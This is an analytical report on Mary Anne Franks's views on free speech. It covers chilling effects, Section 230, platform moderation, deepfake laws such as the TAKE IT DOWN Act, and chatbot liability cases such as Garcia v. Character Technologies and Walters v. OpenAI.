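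A looser standard causes trouble when officials apply it. In Claiborne County, activists noted the names of Black shoppers who ignored the boycott and read them out at meetings, and some of these shoppers suffered violence, including gunfire at a house. A judge who asked only whether Evers had disregarded a substantial risk of harm could easily have ruled against him. His targets were not more powerful than he was, so the "last girl" principle would not clearly have protected him either. Franks could argue that the boycott's cause justified the risk, but Mississippi's judges in that period would have decided whether it did.

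Franks's remaining objection is that protecting hateful speakers seldom protects anyone else. People who protest against police violence still get shot at, she says, and women who speak about sexual assault get sued. Vile responds by citing recent wins by people he calls "modern-day Davids", such as the writer E. Jean Carroll's two defamation verdicts against Donald Trump. Those verdicts are poor examples because Carroll was suing over speech, and First Amendment doctrine makes such suits harder to win. *Claiborne* is a much better answer, but Franks says only that such benefits are rare, and a handful of Supreme Court victories don't show how often protesters get real help from the law.

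Franks would reverse the theory with her "last girl" principle, under which protection starts with the most vulnerable speaker and extends to everyone else. She compares this to universal design in architecture, where planning for people of different heights and abilities produces a better building for everyone. She quotes a similar ACLU statement that denying rights to "society's most vulnerable members" endangers everyone's rights. Franks calls the sentiment admirable but objects to the clients the ACLU applies it to.

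The comparison with buildings works best for measures that give people access to speech. A university that makes it safe for a shy or frightened student to speak probably makes it easier for others too. The comparison works less well for prohibitions, because a rule that silences one person for another's benefit doesn't serve both, as a ramp does. The principle protects everyone only if judges turn the last girl's protection into a general rule, which the Nazi can then invoke as well.

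Greg Lukianoff argues the opposite in a Substack post that Collins excerpts. He says a majority in a democracy needs no special protection for its speech because it can protect itself by voting. Only people whose opinions are unpopular with the majority or the ruling elite need that protection. He adds that the civil rights, women's and gay rights movements made rapid progress only when courts began to interpret the First Amendment strongly in the 1950s. The timing gives his argument some support, but the abolitionists and suffragists won without that help. People also have forms of power other than votes. Women make up about half the electorate, but men have still harassed them into silence.

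### Censorship in 2025

Vile's objection is probably the hardest for Franks to answer. He writes that she distrusts the people who hold power in the United States, yet seems untroubled that those same people would decide whom to censor if the First Amendment did not restrain them. He published this in January 2025, two days after Trump returned to office.

Two months later Franks testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2025), named for the allegation that officials, researchers and technology companies had conspired to suppress conservative speech. In her *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2025), she called the allegation a myth and accused the Trump administration of the greatest assault on the First Amendment since the Red Scare. By censorship she meant government purges of books and words, threats of jail or deportation over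 speech, and attempts to force universities, law firms and businesses to adopt official views. She did not count criticism, private refusals to carry speech, or the government's own advocacy and funding choices.

Her main authority was *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court sided with Jehovah's Witnesses whose children refused to salute the flag. Franks quoted Justice Robert Jackson's statement that "no official, high or petty" may prescribe what is orthodox in matters of opinion. The Witnesses were a small and widely hated minority, so *Barnette* was another victory for outsiders well before the 1960s.

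She also relied on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) for the rule that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them to suppress views. The Court ruled that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun lobby, could pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. The ACLU represented the NRA. Franks had devoted much of her first book to attacking the politics of gun rights, but within a year of the ruling she was citing the NRA's victory to defend universities and law firms, as the bad precedent theory predicts.

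The testimony is consistent with her book, because she has always said that criticism of government deserves wide protection. But it makes Vile's question more pressing, because an administration that she believes punishes dissent would also have a say in prosecuting harmful speech. Its officials could say that protesters create the danger. Franks can reply that such officials will abuse whatever law they have. Yet in her testimony she asked senators to hold the president to the First Amendment, which assumes that a firm rule can still restrain him.

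### Whose silence courts count

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking. Courts usually consider people who avoid lawful speech because they might break a law by accident. This worry led to the rule in *Sullivan*, since critics who had to guarantee every fact would hardly dare to criticise officials. In her 2019 article, Franks complains that courts give far less attention to people silenced by threats, harassment and the exposure of private information. In her view, exaggerated worry about chilling effects has produced a "hothouse effect", an overprotective approach that shields free speech from any competition or challenge.

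*Counterman* is her clearest example. Billy Counterman's messages frightened the singer Coles Whalen so badly that she stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two because the state had not shown that he was aware that they might be taken as threats. The Court left the stalking law in place, although Trouillard suggests that it was struck down, and required recklessness rather than the intention to terrorise that Vile suggests. Justice Elena Kagan considered requiring more than recklessness but decided that this would leave too many threats unpunished.

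Trouillard, following Franks, slightly overstates the case in saying that the Court took no interest in the chilling effect on the victim. Kagan described Whalen's cancelled performances and treated the harm of threats as a reason not to protect speakers further. But she counted the cancellations as part of Whalen's suffering and not as lost speech, while she weighed in Counterman's favor the lawful speech of people who might fear prosecution. Franks is right that the usual analysis leaves out the speech lost when a singer leaves the stage.

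*Counterman* may still help speakers whom Franks admires. A police officer injured at a 2016 protest in Louisiana sued the Black Lives Matter organiser DeRay Mckesson, who had not thrown the object that hit him. When the Supreme Court declined to hear Mckesson's appeal in 2024, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that *Counterman* had made clear that negligence is not enough to hold someone liable for incitement.

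Franks's other example is the suit that Johnny Depp won against Amber Heard. In a 2018 *Washington Post* article, Heard called herself "a public figure representing domestic abuse" without naming him. A Virginia jury found in 2022 that she had defamed him and awarded him $15 million, which a state cap on punitive damages reduced to $10.35 million. The jury also awarded Heard $2 million over a statement by Depp's lawyer. Trouillard writes that nobody invoked the chilling effect on Heard's behalf, but the rule from *Sullivan* did apply, and the jurors found that she had knowingly or recklessly published falsehoods.

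The verdict therefore shows the limits of the rule more than a refusal to apply it. Jurors who disbelieve a woman's account of abuse will often conclude that she lied, and the rule then no longer protects her. In 2020, a judge in London had taken the opposite view of the facts and rejected Depp's libel suit against *The Sun*, even though English law is harder on defendants. Whatever the truth about the marriage, other women could reasonably take the American verdict as a warning.

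*Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (2016) provides some evidence of how common private chilling effects are. The research institute Data & Society and the Center for Innovative Public Health Research surveyed about 3,000 Americans aged 15 and over for the report. Among internet users, 27 per cent said they had held back from posting something online for fear of harassment. Among those under 30, the figure was 41 per cent for women and 33 per cent for men.

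The survey supports Franks's view that fear of other people silences many Americans, and young women most of all. It does not support her stronger statement, in the 2019 article, that harassment of women and minorities has a greater chilling effect than "any governmental action". She cites research on street harassment and accounts by victims of racist abuse, but none of these sources measures the effect of laws for comparison. A person who once decided not to post something may also have lost much less than one who gave up a career. Still, a court could use such evidence within present doctrine. When a state defends a narrow law against threats or stalking, judges could count the speech of the people the law protects as one of the interests in its favour.

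## Online platforms and AI-generated content

Franks thinks technology companies have encouraged Americans to misunderstand the First Amendment and have profited from the misunderstanding. On the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement podcast, she discussed the survey in which 65 per cent of respondents thought that banning users for their posts violates the First Amendment. She blamed this partly on poor teaching, but also on an industry that has spent more than 20 years telling people that its products are where free speech happens. People who believe this will think they are exercising a constitutional right when they use the product, and will feel censored if the company closes their account.

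In *Curating Cyberspace*, a 2025 essay for Just Security, Franks gives examples of rhetoric that presents the internet as a place for free speech. The internet activist John Perry Barlow declared in 1996 that anyone could express any belief in cyberspace without fear, and Elon Musk called X "the global town square" in 2023. Franks argues that such rhetoric persuaded government to leave the tech industry largely alone while companies collected data and promoted extreme content for profit.

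These quotations from the industry's champions don't show that such statements caused the confusion in the survey. Politicians who accuse platforms of censorship may have contributed as much to it. Some people in the industry also seem to have meant what they said. In her 2019 article, Franks cites the legal scholar Kate Klonick, who found that American lawyers steeped in First Amendment law oversaw the content rules at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The confusion can also hurt the companies. Florida and Texas passed laws to make platforms carry posts they don't want, and people who think a ban violates their rights are likely to support such laws.

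### Private refusals and state bans

Franks compares a platform that removes a post to a pedestrian who walks past someone handing out leaflets, because both decline to pass on a message and neither is censoring anybody. In her 2019 article, she praises companies that used this freedom to decline. Reddit banned intimate images posted without consent in 2015, months after its users had circulated nude photographs hacked from more than 100 celebrities. In 2018, YouTube, Facebook, Apple and eventually Twitter removed material by Alex Jones or banned him.

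She also claims that such measures have led to more speech by more diverse groups. She cites an article by the researcher Jon Penney on whether laws against online harassment encourage people to speak, but this is only indirect evidence about company bans.

Civil libertarians worry about the size of the platform companies. Franks quotes Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, who suggested that a platform can become "too big to censor". Franks writes that platforms have "arguably greater power" over free speech norms than many government bodies. If so, their decisions can seriously damage public debate even though the First Amendment does not apply to them. Franks argues that people should respond by discussing what a good platform would be for, rather than pretending that it is a government.

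Franks is much less patient with complaints about "cancel culture". Trouillard reports that she treats it as a vague idea that covers everything from mild criticism to being fired and rests mostly on anecdotes. Franks thinks conservatives use it to distract from state censorship, such as Florida's laws on what schools may teach about race and gender, and the removal of books from public libraries. She also blames liberals who treat the two as equally serious.

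Corn-Revere objected at Brooklyn Law School that the book denies cancel culture exists and dismisses the complaint about it as "a shell game". According to the school, he said cancel culture comes from both left and right and violates a culture of free expression.

He has a point, and Franks's own account of chilling effects supports it. She argues that private abuse silences women and minorities. A lecturer who keeps quiet because colleagues might campaign for her dismissal is also silenced by fear of private people. Franks can reply that a boycott is itself speech, whereas a threat of violence is not worth protecting, and that only state bans can violate the First Amendment. That is a good reason to worry more about state bans, but private pressure can still silence people.

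### Section 230 and the book's remedies

Franks would keep Section 230's protection for removing posts and cut back its protection for hosting them. In the Just Security essay, she points out that a newspaper may be liable for the opinion articles it prints but not for those it turns down. Courts have spared platforms that liability for what they host, even when the platforms knew a post was unlawful and profited from it.

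Her argument relies on two decisions from 2024. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, on the Florida and Texas laws, the Supreme Court said that platforms have a First Amendment right to choose which posts appear in their feeds. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, though Franks writes that it resolved the case on standing. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court considered the death of a young girl who had tried a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had allegedly shown her. The judges reasoned that if a platform's selection is its own expression, a lawsuit over the selection is not about somebody else's speech, so Section 230 does not block it. Franks concedes that most courts disagree.

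She therefore wants Congress to grant immunity for content that platforms present or promote only under three conditions:

- The content is speech and not conduct.
- A third party supplied all of it, and the platform did not solicit or encourage it.
- The platform has not shown "deliberate indifference" to the harm it causes.

The reasoning in *Anderson* has a drawback for Franks, because if a platform's selection is its own expression, the First Amendment protects that selection too. Parents might win a lawsuit over a deadly stunt, but nobody could win one merely because an algorithm promoted racist opinions. Kosseff (2019) made a related point in *The View from the Cult*, a sympathetic essay on Franks's first book. *The New York Times* had blamed Section 230 for hate speech online, and had to print a correction because the First Amendment protects most such speech anyway. Changing Section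 230 would do little about much of the dehumanising propaganda and election lies that Franks lists among the harms in her Just Security essay.

Vile thinks Franks's questions about Section 230 are legitimate, but objects that nobody holds a telephone company liable for a threat made over the phone. The comparison works for private messages but not for posts that a platform recommends, because a telephone company doesn't choose who hears a call.

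The Cato Institute's *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation* raises a more practical objection, that platforms facing liability would remove lawful posts to be safe and that only large companies could afford the legal costs. Franks's "deliberate indifference" condition reduces this danger, since a platform that did not know about a problem would keep its immunity. But anyone could send a complaint and then argue that the platform knew.

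Franks also wants the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to act against social media companies for false advertising, because they call their services free while harvesting users' data for profit. She proposes fees to subsidise journalism, public education, universities, community centres and small businesses, so that people have other places to speak and debate.

Vile replies that this would make social media less available to the poor and put government in the position of favouring some news organisations over others. The first objection depends on who pays, since poor users may lose nothing if the companies use their advertising income. The second is more serious, although a fixed formula, such as a payment for each reporter employed, would leave officials less room to reward their friends.

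Relying on the FTC is also risky. In *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (2025), a Lawfare podcast hosted by Renée DiResta, Franks herself warned that the Trump administration might use the agency against companies the president disliked. She said this after Trump had moved to dismiss the FTC's Democratic commissioners.

### Deepfakes and unanswerable speech

*Fearless Speech* seems to say little about generative AI. Neither Vile nor Trouillard mentions it in reviewing the book, and Franks did not bring it up when she discussed the book on the UC podcast. She has expressed her views on AI mostly in her other work.

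Defenders of free speech often say that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote this in *Whitney*, but Franks points out in her 2019 article that he meant it only if there was time for discussion to expose the falsehood. She adds that some speech does harm that no discussion can undo. A woman cannot refute a nude photograph of herself or her published home address, because both may be genuine. Franks also counts eliminationist propaganda, stalking and deepfakes as "unanswerable speech", which "can only be prohibited, not countered".

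In the National Constitution Center's panel discussion *Constitutional Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Franks explained why a victim of a sexual deepfake cannot remove the harm by saying the image is fake. Even a website that labels every picture as fake is still exploiting a woman's likeness without her consent, and that harm does not depend on anyone believing the picture.

Franks's argument is weaker for political deepfakes, where the harm comes mainly from deception. She relies on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe something more readily when they have seen it before, and says that viewers remember a fake image but not the correction. But the effect does not show that corrections are useless. A politician accused of taking a bribe can also produce witnesses and has journalists who will listen to him. It would be more accurate to say that a reply often fails to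 repair the harm from a political deepfake and almost never repairs the harm from a sexual one.

Franks called women and girls "canaries in the coal mine" for AI abuse. In the 1990s, people pasted actresses' faces onto pornographic pictures, and most people dismissed this as part of being famous. By 2024, the victims ranged from Taylor Swift to high school girls in New Jersey. Franks thinks the law would have been better prepared for deepfakes of politicians if it had taken the earlier victims seriously.

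Franks supported a bill by Representative Joseph Morelle, whose office she had advised, against "sexually explicit digital forgeries", and praised its careful definitions. She did not ask for a ban on deepfakes in general. She compared the bill to laws against fraud, counterfeiting and impersonation, which also punish false representations that do serious damage.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In 2025 Congress passed the first major federal law on such images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, unanimously in the Senate and by 409 votes to 2 in the House. Trump signed it on 19 May, and Common Sense Media's *Statement on the Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) welcomed it as a protection for children. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, authentic or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms must remove such an image, and known copies, within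 48 hours of a complaint from the victim or a representative. They had a year to set up a complaints system, so this duty has applied since May 2026. The FTC enforces the removal duty and can treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice.

Franks and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had wanted a federal criminal law for over a decade, and she called the criminal part "basically good" on the Lawfare podcast. She thought it narrower and clearer than most state laws. Her main objection was to an exception for people who appear in the image. Congress presumably wanted to protect people who share selfies, but the exception could also cover a man who secretly films himself having sex with a woman, because he appears in the recording.

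Franks was much more critical of the takedown part. According to OPB (2025), her organisation called it unconstitutionally vague and overbroad, and warned that platforms might have to remove a journalist's photographs. Franks pointed out that the takedown part lacks the careful exceptions in the criminal part. US copyright law has a similar complaints system, but it penalises people who lie in a complaint. Without such penalties, she expected so many false complaints that real victims would wait longer for help. She said she hoped technology companies would ask a court to block this part of the Act.

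Franks also argued that the takedown provision might not cover deepfakes, because its term "intimate visual depiction" comes from an older law about authentic images. That reading is doubtful, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

Civil liberties groups made many of the same points. A February 2025 letter to senators, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), called the distribution of these images profoundly harmful but said the bill would also lead to the removal of other speech. Becca Branum of the CDT explained on the podcast that a single post earns a platform almost nothing, so deleting it is cheaper than investigating the complaint or risking trouble with the FTC. EFF expected companies to rely on automated filters, which often flag lawful commentary and news reports. It also feared that powerful people would abuse the system,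 noting that Trump told Congress he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

Franks's position fits awkwardly with her earlier complaint that courts worry too much about chilling effects. Courts strike down vague and overbroad laws partly because of that worry, and in 2025 she called a law meant to help the victims she represents both vague and overbroad. She can consistently say that courts exaggerate the danger but that it is real in this case, though she will find it harder to dismiss civil libertarians' worries when she shares them. She remained annoyed with some of them because, she said, they had called her narrower bills censorship for years, and she found it suspicious that former critics now supported a much broader one.

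### Satire and political deepfakes

The case against broad deepfake laws is strongest in politics. First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's count of 22 laws on political deepfakes since 2019. California passed one in 2024 that restricted deceptive election content and required a label on satire. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, partly because the required label would have filled the screen in his video. The judge struck the law down in 2025.

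Franks's ideal of fearless speech gives satirists little help. Kohls was mocking the vice president, who was far more powerful than he was, but Franks requires fearless speakers to be sincere, which excludes parodists because they play a part. Her principle that criticism of officials deserves wide protection would help him more. The TAKE IT DOWN Act threatens satire less than the California law did, because it covers only intimate images and, among forgeries, only those that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. A defendant might argue that a prominent "fake" label takes an image outside that definition, but on Franks's account of the harm, the label should make no difference.

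### Who is reckless when software speaks

At the 2024 panel, Franks asked whether speech must have a human source, but did not answer. The following application of her definitions to AI is this report's, not hers. An AI model cannot produce fearless speech because, like Foucault's king, it risks nothing by speaking. A company may retrain or withdraw a model whose answers embarrass the company, but this endangers the model only if it has interests of its own. A person can still use AI to speak fearlessly. For example, a dissident who has a model translate her leaflets and then signs them risks arrest.

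Recklessness requires someone who consciously disregards a risk, so it makes more sense to look for it in the people involved:

- A user who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate and publishes it is at least reckless, and often means to hurt her.
- A developer who sells an app for undressing women in photographs knows what customers will do with it. The developer of a general-purpose model has a better defence, which depends on how likely misuse was and what safeguards the company left out.
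- A company that runs a chatbot or a platform becomes reckless if it learns of serious harm and carries on without a good reason.

This approach would conflict with part of the White House's 2026 proposals on AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, the White House advises against letting states hold a developer responsible for other people's illegal uses of its model. Such a rule could protect even the developer of the undressing app. It would be less relevant when a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, because there may be no third party who broke the law.

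Section 230 is also less likely to protect chatbots than social networks. It covers information that somebody else provides, and an article in the libertarian magazine Reason argues that a chatbot provides its own. The statute's definition of a provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, which seems to fit a company whose model writes the answer. Franks's complaint about Section 230 therefore applies better to sites where people distribute deepfakes. She said in 2024 that such sites had little incentive to remove deepfakes quickly. At a Senate hearing on the statute, Brad R. Carson asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026).

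### Chatbots in court

Even if Section 230 does not protect chatbot companies, the First Amendment might. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words because users have a right to receive them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so most of the lawsuit could go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

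Also in May 2025, a Georgia court took a more conventional approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court applied ordinary defamation law, including its First Amendment limits, and ruled for OpenAI. It found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that OpenAI had not been at fault and that Walters had suffered no damage.

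FIRE argues that First Amendment doctrine "does not reset itself after each technological advance". This seems right as far as users are concerned. If chatbot output were not speech at all, a state could order chatbots to stop criticising its governor, and people who rely on them for news would have a much weaker case against the order. Franks has good reason to fear such a power, given what she told the Senate about the Trump administration. The approach in *Walters* avoids this problem and still lets a victim sue when a company's fault causes harm the law already recognises. It offers less to a family like Garcia's, which complained about a product that drew in a vulnerable child, not about any particular false statement.
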